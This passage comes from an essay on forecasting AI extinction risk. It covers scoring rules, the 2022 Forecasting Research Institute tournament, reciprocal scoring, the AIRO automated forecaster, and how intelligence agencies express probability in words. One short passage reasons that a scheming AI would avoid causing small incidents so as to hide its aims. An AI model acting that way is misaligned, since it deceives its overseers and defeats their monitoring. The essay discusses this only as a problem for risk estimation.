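Narayanan and Kapoor base another objection on the infinite penalty in the last row. Because the logarithmic score so heavily punishes a probability that is too low, they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. In fact, the rule rewards reporting the mean. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million and 10% confident that it is 10%. She should report about 1%. That is the right figure for anyone deciding whether to buy protection, even though it is ten thousand times her median and might look like exaggeration. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the rule rewards the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call someone's true belief.

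### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Suppose forecaster A puts extinction at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record on everyday questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say A's better record gives us no reason to prefer A's figure. A might be slightly better at everyday questions and still overestimate rare events by a factor of thousands, an error that would barely affect A's total score.

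People who know little about an unlikely risk sometimes overestimate it because they are wary of sounding too certain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

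Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F scores better than G.

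These numbers depend on F and G forecasting *different* sets of events. Luck can then hide F's advantage, since either of them might get more of the unpredictable questions. The calculation in the essay's footnote compares the expected gap between the scores with a variance of about 0.1, then drops the constants and keeps only the powers of G's minimum, ε = 0.01. That gives 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With the constants included, F and G would each have to make about 2 billion forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is more than the essay's figure, and about 2 trillion under the Brier score.

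But nobody who wanted to compare F with G would give them different questions. On the same questions, they give identical answers 99% of the time, and their scores differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε. If such an event happens, G does better by ln(ε/*p*). If it doesn't, F does better by about ε − *p*. F's average lead per question is therefore

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\Big[(\varepsilon-p)-p\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\Big]dp \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=2.5\times10^{-5},$$

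and the variance of the lead is almost the same number,

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}p\Big(\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\Big)^2dp=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=2.5\times10^{-5}.$$

For a 95% chance that F is ahead after *N* questions, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This gives

$$N=\frac{1.645^2\times 2.5\times10^{-5}}{(2.5\times10^{-5})^2}\approx 108{,}000.$$

| Forecasts needed from each | Different questions | Same questions |
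|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | about 2 billion | about 110,000 |
| Brier score | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |

Only about 1,100 of the 108,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the other 107,000 or so make no difference. (The bell-curve approximation gives a total that is a little low, because only five or six of the rare events will happen. An exact calculation gives nearly 140,000 questions, about 1,400 of them on rare events.) An organiser who asked only about rare events could catch G with a thousand or so questions, which is a lot of work but possible.

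A and B would be even easier to tell apart. If A gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either A's estimates are too high or an outcome with a 5% chance has occurred.

Another reason to compare forecasters on the same questions is that an average score over questions they choose for themselves partly measures how well they choose. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid hard questions, even when they know the exact probability. Someone with an average of 0.09, for instance, should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%.

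So "undetectable" is too strong for a forecaster who never goes below 1%. It is more accurate for much smaller probabilities, because the number of questions about rare events needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take over 100,000 questions about events rarer than that.

The larger difficulty is that the thousand questions would have to be about things like bank failures and freak storms. Doing well on them would show that a forecaster's 1% isn't just the lowest number they are comfortable with, but not that they know anything about advanced AI. The point about rare events therefore adds less to Narayanan and Kapoor's case than it seems to, and their case depends mostly on the claim that skill doesn't transfer.

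### What the 2022 tournament found

The most thorough attempt to get good estimates was the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar explains that its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. For one question, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor give the spread of the answers.

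| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. The experts also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them gave estimates of 0.25% or less, below the typical superforecaster's estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the worried participants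 were wrong, because superforecasters also faced little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about standard AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

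If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the olympiad result alone should multiply our odds in favour of the experts by 8.6/2.3, or nearly 4. Including the other three questions raises the factor to about 65. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four results were independent, but they all depend heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022. Together they are probably worth little more than one or two independent questions.

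Across all 38 questions, the experts also lost their advantage and were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Some of the questions were about climate technology, and experts in that field had been too optimistic. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

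The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the participants' accuracy so far is almost no help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. Using only the AI questions might be more informative, but there were few of them, and someone who correctly predicts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

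Still, a forecaster who has been wrong about how fast AI would advance should probably change their risk estimate too. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect such AI by 2070 should therefore raise their estimates about fourfold, which would still leave them well below the experts.

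Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had been the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, and these results suggest that their skill transfers poorly even to near-term questions about AI. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it counts most heavily against superforecasters, whose estimates they said deserved more trust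 than those of AI experts.

Waiting until 2030 may not settle much either. In the institute's later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would bring them closer together. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group and the sceptics started about 25 percentage points apart, and that the best question they found would be expected to close about one point of that gap. Their disagreement was largely about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

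### Scoring forecasters against each other

For its long-range questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve. The reasoning, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that if everybody expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. For example, the best way to guess what ten careful strangers will say about a building's height is to estimate the height yourself.

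The method has done well on questions whose answers later became known. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on such questions. Those who tried to predict other forecasters were as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups beat a control group. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), notes that the first group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy. But it points out that they were predicting a separately recruited panel of superforecasters. Predicting people already known to be good forecasters is easier to defend than having everyone predict each other.

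In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. Hadshar reports that those who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI.

| Median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 | All | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

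The evidence that better forecasters give lower numbers is thin. The best fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts'. As Hadshar says, superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's views.

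Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a shared mistake. Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 5% because they all believe the same flawed argument, and a tenth finds the flaw and concludes the risk is 0.1%. The tenth will get the best score by predicting 5%. If the nine had said 0.1% and the tenth had discovered a real danger, the tenth would still score best by matching them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the method assumes both that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers. They doubt the first assumption because there is so little evidence about extinction. The second also looks doubtful, since the tournament published its medians.

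### Smaller harms as a test

Another way to avoid the problem is to forecast disasters that people would survive. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, does this with AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it on 11 September. Four leading language models search the web and give probabilities, and AIRO reports the median. The models repeat this every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

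At launch, AIRO estimated a 0.01% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A few months before the launch, the institute's panel of human experts had estimated 2% for 2050. The under-5% figure that Harford reported for 2050 is lower than AIRO's 6% at launch.

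AIRO also covers much smaller events, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which misaligned AI does harm. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage, because we can observe smaller losses and might learn something about larger ones from them. If the estimates from AIRO's models were 5% for many different incidents and half of those incidents happened, we would have good reason to distrust the models' 6% estimate for catastrophe.

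AI forecasters could also help with the counting problem, since they can easily answer a thousand questions about rare events. But asking the same question every week doesn't give 52 independent tests a year, because the forecast periods overlap. A year of weekly forecasts about whether a huge cyberattack will happen in the next six months covers only 18 months, or three separate half-years.

Extrapolating from small harms to extinction is much harder. titotal illustrates this with terrorism, for which researchers have records of more than 13,000 attacks. The chance that an attack kills at least *x* people falls steadily as *x* increases, and if that trend continued up to the whole human population, the risk of extinction by terrorism over fifty years would be about 3 in a billion. titotal advises against taking that number seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation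 covers another seven. If the chance is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), seven more powers of ten multiply it by 10^(−7*a*), so changing *a* from 1 to 1.5 makes the answer about 3,000 times smaller. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to extrapolate from, and they come from systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

Asteroids are different because a large impact is physically much like a small one. A takeover may not be a larger version of today's accidents. A scheming AI would have a reason to avoid causing small incidents, so a few years without incidents could mean that the systems were either safe or scheming. Small harms are probably a better guide to AI-assisted crime, where a group that tries something terrible is likely to have had less successful predecessors.

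Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but like the humans they have underestimated AI progress. When the institute tested them about a year earlier, they were also much worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if AI improves faster than expected. AIRO asks its models this question, and their estimates for 2030 rise by a factor of 1.42 if AI advances faster than their median forecast.

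### Governing without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments rely on probabilities whether or not they write them down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly ever say what number they are starting from. He would like them to have published forecasts to argue from, as they do for inflation, where economists have regularly surveyed forecasters since the 1960s.

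Refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk zero, and policy decisions still imply an estimate of it. A government that rejects a safety measure costing a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is acting as though the risk were below 5%. It may be right, but its implied estimate has no reference class either.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a bet of this kind themselves. They write that restricting AI development is not only unnecessary but likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. That claim compares two probabilities of an unprecedented event, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of it if forecasts are so unreliable. They argue that the two sides should be treated differently because people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the risk, and governments don't always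 apply it. For example, a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The same reader suggested also checking that the policies help if the risk is high. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's test would rule out any measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe.

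Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable answers about very small probabilities. The public's estimates fell so far when his institute asked for odds that the problem is clearly serious. He also accepts that policymakers will find it hard to rely on a number from strangers without the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind any figure they publish.

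Another reader of the essay pointed out that it isn't clear what an AI risk estimate assumes about attempts to prevent the disaster. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction by asteroid would be about 0%, but it would be a mistake to close the deflection programme for that reason. We can calculate the asteroid risk without deflection to see what the programme achieves, but there is no obvious way to do the same for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. A low estimate that already assumes a lot of safety work is therefore a poor argument for cutting that work.

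People sometimes agree about what to do without agreeing on the probability of a risk. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

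## Are words safer than numbers? What intelligence analysts found

Intelligence analysts also have to judge how likely events are that may happen only once, such as an invasion, for readers who will act on the answer. They have mostly used words rather than numbers. Some AI researchers do too. Christiano, for example, spoke of a "meaningful risk" in September 2026 and a "high risk" in November. American analysts have been learning since the 1950s how readers interpret such phrases.

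### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

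Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members what probability of an attack they had meant. Each had a different figure in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%, even though they had all approved the same sentence.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but soon decided that their evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the odds and had only five bands. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points.

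They kept "possible" for important events that analysts couldn't put any odds on. Kent pointed out that in a race between ten horses it is possible that any of them will win, even one with three legs. They also ruled that nobody should add an adjective to the word, since a phrase like "serious possibility" sounds as if it gives odds when it doesn't.

Kent soon gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called "poets", said he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss the writer's exact meaning. Kent admitted that they were right about the readers, but said he was "not reconciled" to this and deplored it.

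### What the words meant to their readers

David Wark measured the problem in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal. He sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and got replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or said that no number fit. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common one.

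| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10 | 77% | 10 | 79% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
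| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Only 16 of the 41 expressions passed. They included most versions of "probable" and "likely", stronger terms such as "almost certainly", and a few phrases with "chance". The test was also lenient. It allowed a range of 20 percentage points, so someone who means 60% by "probably" and someone who means 80% count as agreeing.

The 50s in the table may be another case of "I don't know" being recorded as "fifty-fifty". If people marked several adjacent numbers, Wark recorded the middle one, so anyone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90%, as Kent did, counted as a 50.

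Wark also asked about expressions of time and quantity. Of those who answered, 19% thought "the next few years" meant two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. A warning that AI could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years, therefore contains three expressions on which Wark's professionals disagreed: "could", "possibly" and "the next few years".

Policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities to the same words than analysts did. If the same is true of statements about AI risk, governments may hear less danger in a researcher's words than the researcher intended. But all of Wark's respondents worked with intelligence reports, and he warned that the survey was informal enough that colleagues could have influenced each other.

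### The percentages trial of 1976

In 1974 and 1975, Pentagon officials, including Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, complained that intelligence reports stated conclusions without showing how uncertain they were. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the experiment that followed.

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main product lines. Each percentage gave the probability that a judgment was right, and a separate letter, from A (high) to C (low), gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, his analysts could do better too.

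The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the agency's judgment, but few liked the letters. In July the agency extended the percentages to every major judgment in its intelligence notices and dropped the letters. It kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

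Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked numbers may have been more likely to reply. A study in April 1977 found less enthusiasm for numbers. None of the 97 people interviewed, who produced or used intelligence, mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. They seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that the words meant different things to different readers.

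No known document explains why the agency stopped. Marchio thinks that among the most important reasons was that the trial's supporters left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Some analysts in the trial worried that a percentage made a hunch look more exact than it was. Congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises also left the agencies little time for questions of style.

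Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, recalled that the agency hadn't consistently tracked whether its judgments were accurate. It could have checked whether events it had called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Without that check, the survey showed only that readers felt more confident, which would be dangerous rather than helpful if the judgments were poor.

### Directive 203 and its British counterpart

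Interest in how analysts express uncertainty revived after the attacks of September 2001 and the discovery that Iraq didn't have the weapons that US agencies had described. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) note that virtually every intelligence organisation that set a policy after the Iraq failure chose standard verbal terms.

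Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US analysts who express a probability in words to choose from one of two sets of seven terms. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which also has seven bands.

| Directive 203 terms | Range | UK yardstick term | Range |
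|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | up to 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely; probable | 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
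| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% or more |

The American bands share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which discourage arguments about whether something is 20% or 21% but leave no term for 22% or exactly 50%. The British scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to abolish.

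The same word can mean different things to allies. A 12% risk is "very unlikely" in Washington and "highly unlikely" in London, but "unlikely" at NATO, whose five-band scale uses that word for 10% to 40%.

Both national scales suit ordinary political events better than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Under Directive 203, 3% is "almost no chance" and 0.38% falls below the lowest band. On the British yardstick, both are a "remote chance", as is one in a million. Turner's estimate that AI has a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years would be "unlikely" on both scales.

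The directive's other rules require analysts to explain what their uncertainty comes from, state the assumptions that a judgment depends on, and say whether the judgment differs from earlier published ones. Where appropriate, analysts should also name signs that would change their minds. Under the rules on accuracy, they should address the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome", so they have to specify the outcome and time horizon, which many AI risk estimates leave vague.

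An analyst can also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", to show how well supported a judgment is. But analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers might confuse how good the evidence is with how probable the event is.

Two later technical amendments dealt mainly with the ombudsman for analysts and annual training, and left the bands and the ban unchanged. In April 2026 the directive was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

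It is less clear that analysts follow the directive. According to the DoD Inspector General (2023), new analysts at US Cyber Command and three other military intelligence organisations received no training in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the scale. They say analysts constantly write "likely" and "unlikely" but find seven categories too fussy, and they propose four. The complaint is partly mistaken, since the scale doesn't require accuracy to within five points and its "unlikely" band is 25 points wide. The observation about usage is more worrying, because "likely" is one of the directive's own terms. If analysts use it without having 55% to 80% in mind, the official table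 will mislead the readers who consult it.

### Do readers follow the key?

Defining a term helps only if readers know the definition. In Wintle, Fraser and colleagues' *Verbal probabilities* (2019), 924 members of the public read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first saw only the words, the second could open a table of Directive 203 ranges, the third could hover over the term to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

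After reading each statement, people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Wintle and colleagues then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15%, while the directive defines it as 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

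The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the ranges in brackets. The table and the note that appeared on hovering made little difference. In a pilot study, only 4 of the 12 people who could hover noticed they could, though the main survey told people about it. A glossary at the back of a report is therefore a poor substitute for writing the range into the sentence.

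The overlap measure penalises some readers unfairly. If the official range is 40% to 60% and a reader gives 45% to 55%, the overlap is only 50%, although the reader's range lies entirely within the official one. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the same data with a measure that gives such a reader full marks. Agreement rose in every group, but the advantage of the brackets remained. Mandel and Irwin suggest that organisations could drop the words and print only the range.

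Mandel and Irwin tested that suggestion themselves in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), with 1,202 people in Canada and the US. This is the experiment in which numbers reduced the fifty-fifty blip. Everyone first saw NATO's scale, though some of the people who would later get only words saw it without the numbers. They then read about a humanitarian crisis involving 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst told one group that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half the civilians would survive (or die). A second group got a numerical range instead, "60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%", and a third got both the word and the range.

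People understood the analyst better with the range than with the word alone, and they distinguished low risks from high ones more clearly. Adding the word to the range gave no further benefit. So the numbers produced the improvement in the earlier bracket experiments, and the word beside them may only make the sentence sound natural.

These experiments are a fairly easy test of numbers, since a person who has just read "60% to 90%" can simply repeat it. They show that a number conveys what the writer meant, but not that the writer's estimate was accurate or that the reader will make a better decision.

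News about AI risk usually reaches people at second or third hand. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell uncertain messages from official documents on subjects such as health and the economy, and found that people were more likely to pass on the message accurately with numbers than with words. But as the retellings of Hinton's 10% show, people can repeat the number correctly and still change the time period it covers.

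### Why speakers prefer words

Several experiments cited by Mandel and Irwin found that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. Even weather forecasters, whom General Wilson held up as an example, tend to use words. In a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words.

People often use words because they are easier to produce than numbers and because they assume their audience can't handle numbers. Mandel and Irwin also mention a less innocent reason, that vague forecasts are hard to check. If a researcher says there is a "real chance" of a serious AI incident next year, her forecast will seem right whether or not one happens. But if she gives a 70% chance to this and many similar events, someone can eventually check whether about 70% of them happened.

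Vague words also make it easier to persuade without lying. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of a takeover at 5% and wants a minister to treat it as 30%. Saying "30%" would be a lie, but "a serious risk" is consistent with 5% and may have the same effect. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments. In one, people described the probabilities of abstract events to others online, and in the other, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. The people giving the descriptions used vague language strategically when they had an incentive to push their audience in one direction.

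A speaker's choice of words can suggest advice that the speaker didn't intend. Someone could describe a 10% risk by saying either "There is a small chance that AI will cause a disaster" or "It is unlikely that AI will cause a disaster". The first draws attention to how a disaster might happen and seems to call for precautions, while the second draws attention to why it might not and sounds reassuring. In one experiment by the psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people were much more willing to recommend a migraine treatment that had "some possibility" of helping than one whose success was "quite uncertain", though the two phrases suggested similar probabilities.

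Kent's chart labelled a 30% chance "improbable", but he wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important was highly significant and that the word would sound much too negative. The problem is worse for AI risk under Directive 203, where a 10% chance of extinction is "very unlikely". That phrase is correct by the directive's definition, but a minister who reads it may not consider the risk any further.

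Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the opposite. This may be a reason to use words when giving advice. But Directive 203 tells analysts not to shape their judgments to support a policy, and an analyst who writes "unlikely" can do so by accident. A researcher who favours precautions can say "10%" and argue for the precautions separately.

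### False precision and blame

The 1976 analysts' worry about false precision has some experimental support. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* compared messages that expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers or not at all. When the uncertainty was about the present, people rated how uncertain the information was at an average of 4.54 with words, 3.70 with numbers and 3.72 with no mention of uncertainty. Giving the uncertainty in numbers apparently made people feel no less certain than leaving it out. When the uncertainty was about the future, the gap between words and numbers was smaller but in the same direction.

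If this also applies to AI risk, adding "2% to 20%" to a 10% estimate might do less than a researcher hopes. Saying plainly that the estimate is a rough judgment could help. Kent's colleagues went further when officials insisted on figures for an imaginary stockpile of nuclear weapons. They feared that the tables might be separated from their warnings, so they printed a caution in red across the tables themselves. A researcher could similarly put the condition in the same sentence as the number, though a headline writer can still cut it.

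Using words instead of numbers removes false precision, but it also discards real information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They rounded each forecast, as if the forecaster could use only a few verbal categories, and scored the original and rounded versions against what happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories that US analysts are told to use. The losses didn't come only from extreme probabilities or questions about the very near future.

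If an analyst's credence is *p* and readers replace it with the middle of the band, *q*, the expected Brier score gets worse by (*q* − *p*)². The middle of "unlikely" is 32.5%, so for an analyst at 21% the expected score rises by about 0.013, or 8%. At the low end, the penalty is close to zero. If an analyst's credence is 1% and readers assume 3%, the middle of "almost no chance", the expected score rises by only 0.0004, even though readers think the risk is three times as high as the analyst does.

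The tournament's questions were about politics and had answers within months or a few years, so rounding may reduce accuracy less in forecasts of extinction. But the verbal bands are wide enough to affect decisions. For example, a safety measure that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the risk is 19% but not if it is 6%, though both risks count as "very unlikely".

Another objection is that numbers invite blame. If an analyst says there is a 10% chance of a coup and one happens, people may say she was wrong, even though coups should follow about one in ten such forecasts. Collins and Mandel's results suggest that words offer little protection from this blame. When an event happened after a forecaster had given it a low probability, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used a word. When the event didn't happen, words did better,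 and for high probabilities the format made no difference. So if no AI disaster happens, which is the most likely result under either forecast, someone who said "10%" may look slightly worse than someone who said "unlikely".

Agencies also need numbers to learn from their mistakes. In 2011 the US National Research Council recommended that analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts wherever possible, because otherwise they can't evaluate their accuracy over time. An institution can sensibly judge analysts on their record over a hundred forecasts without punishing them for a single wrong one.

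### Was bin Laden in the house?

The best-known case against numbers comes from Barack Obama's decision in the spring of 2011 about whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, which found bin Laden there. Obama later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty" without giving him more useful information.

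Obama heard several answers to one question because the analysts disagreed, not because they gave numbers. If everybody had said that bin Laden was "probably" there, the analyst at 60% and the analyst at 95% would have seemed to agree, as Kent's colleagues had over Yugoslavia. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, was at 60%. He explained to Obama that the analysts had the same information but different past experiences, and that those who had lived through the mistake over Iraq's weapons were more cautious. Without the numbers, perhaps nobody would have asked for that explanation.

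Obama's description of the odds as a coin flip also left out information in the estimates. Four of the reported figures, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average about 69%. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that when advisers disagree, decision-makers should combine the estimates into one figure rather than default to fifty-fifty, and ask separately how far new information might move it.

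The difference between 50% and 69% matters only if it could have changed Obama's decision. If the raid was worth launching at any probability above 40%, he could ignore the difference. If he needed at least 60%, his own estimate of 50% was a reason not to launch it. The raid's success doesn't settle which estimate was best, since someone at 60% and someone at 95% would both have thought bin Laden was probably there.

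AI researchers' estimates differ much more than those of Obama's advisers, so an average would hide more disagreement. It would still be a mistake to conclude from figures of 1% and 50% that the chance is even because nobody knows it.

### What does "low confidence" mean?

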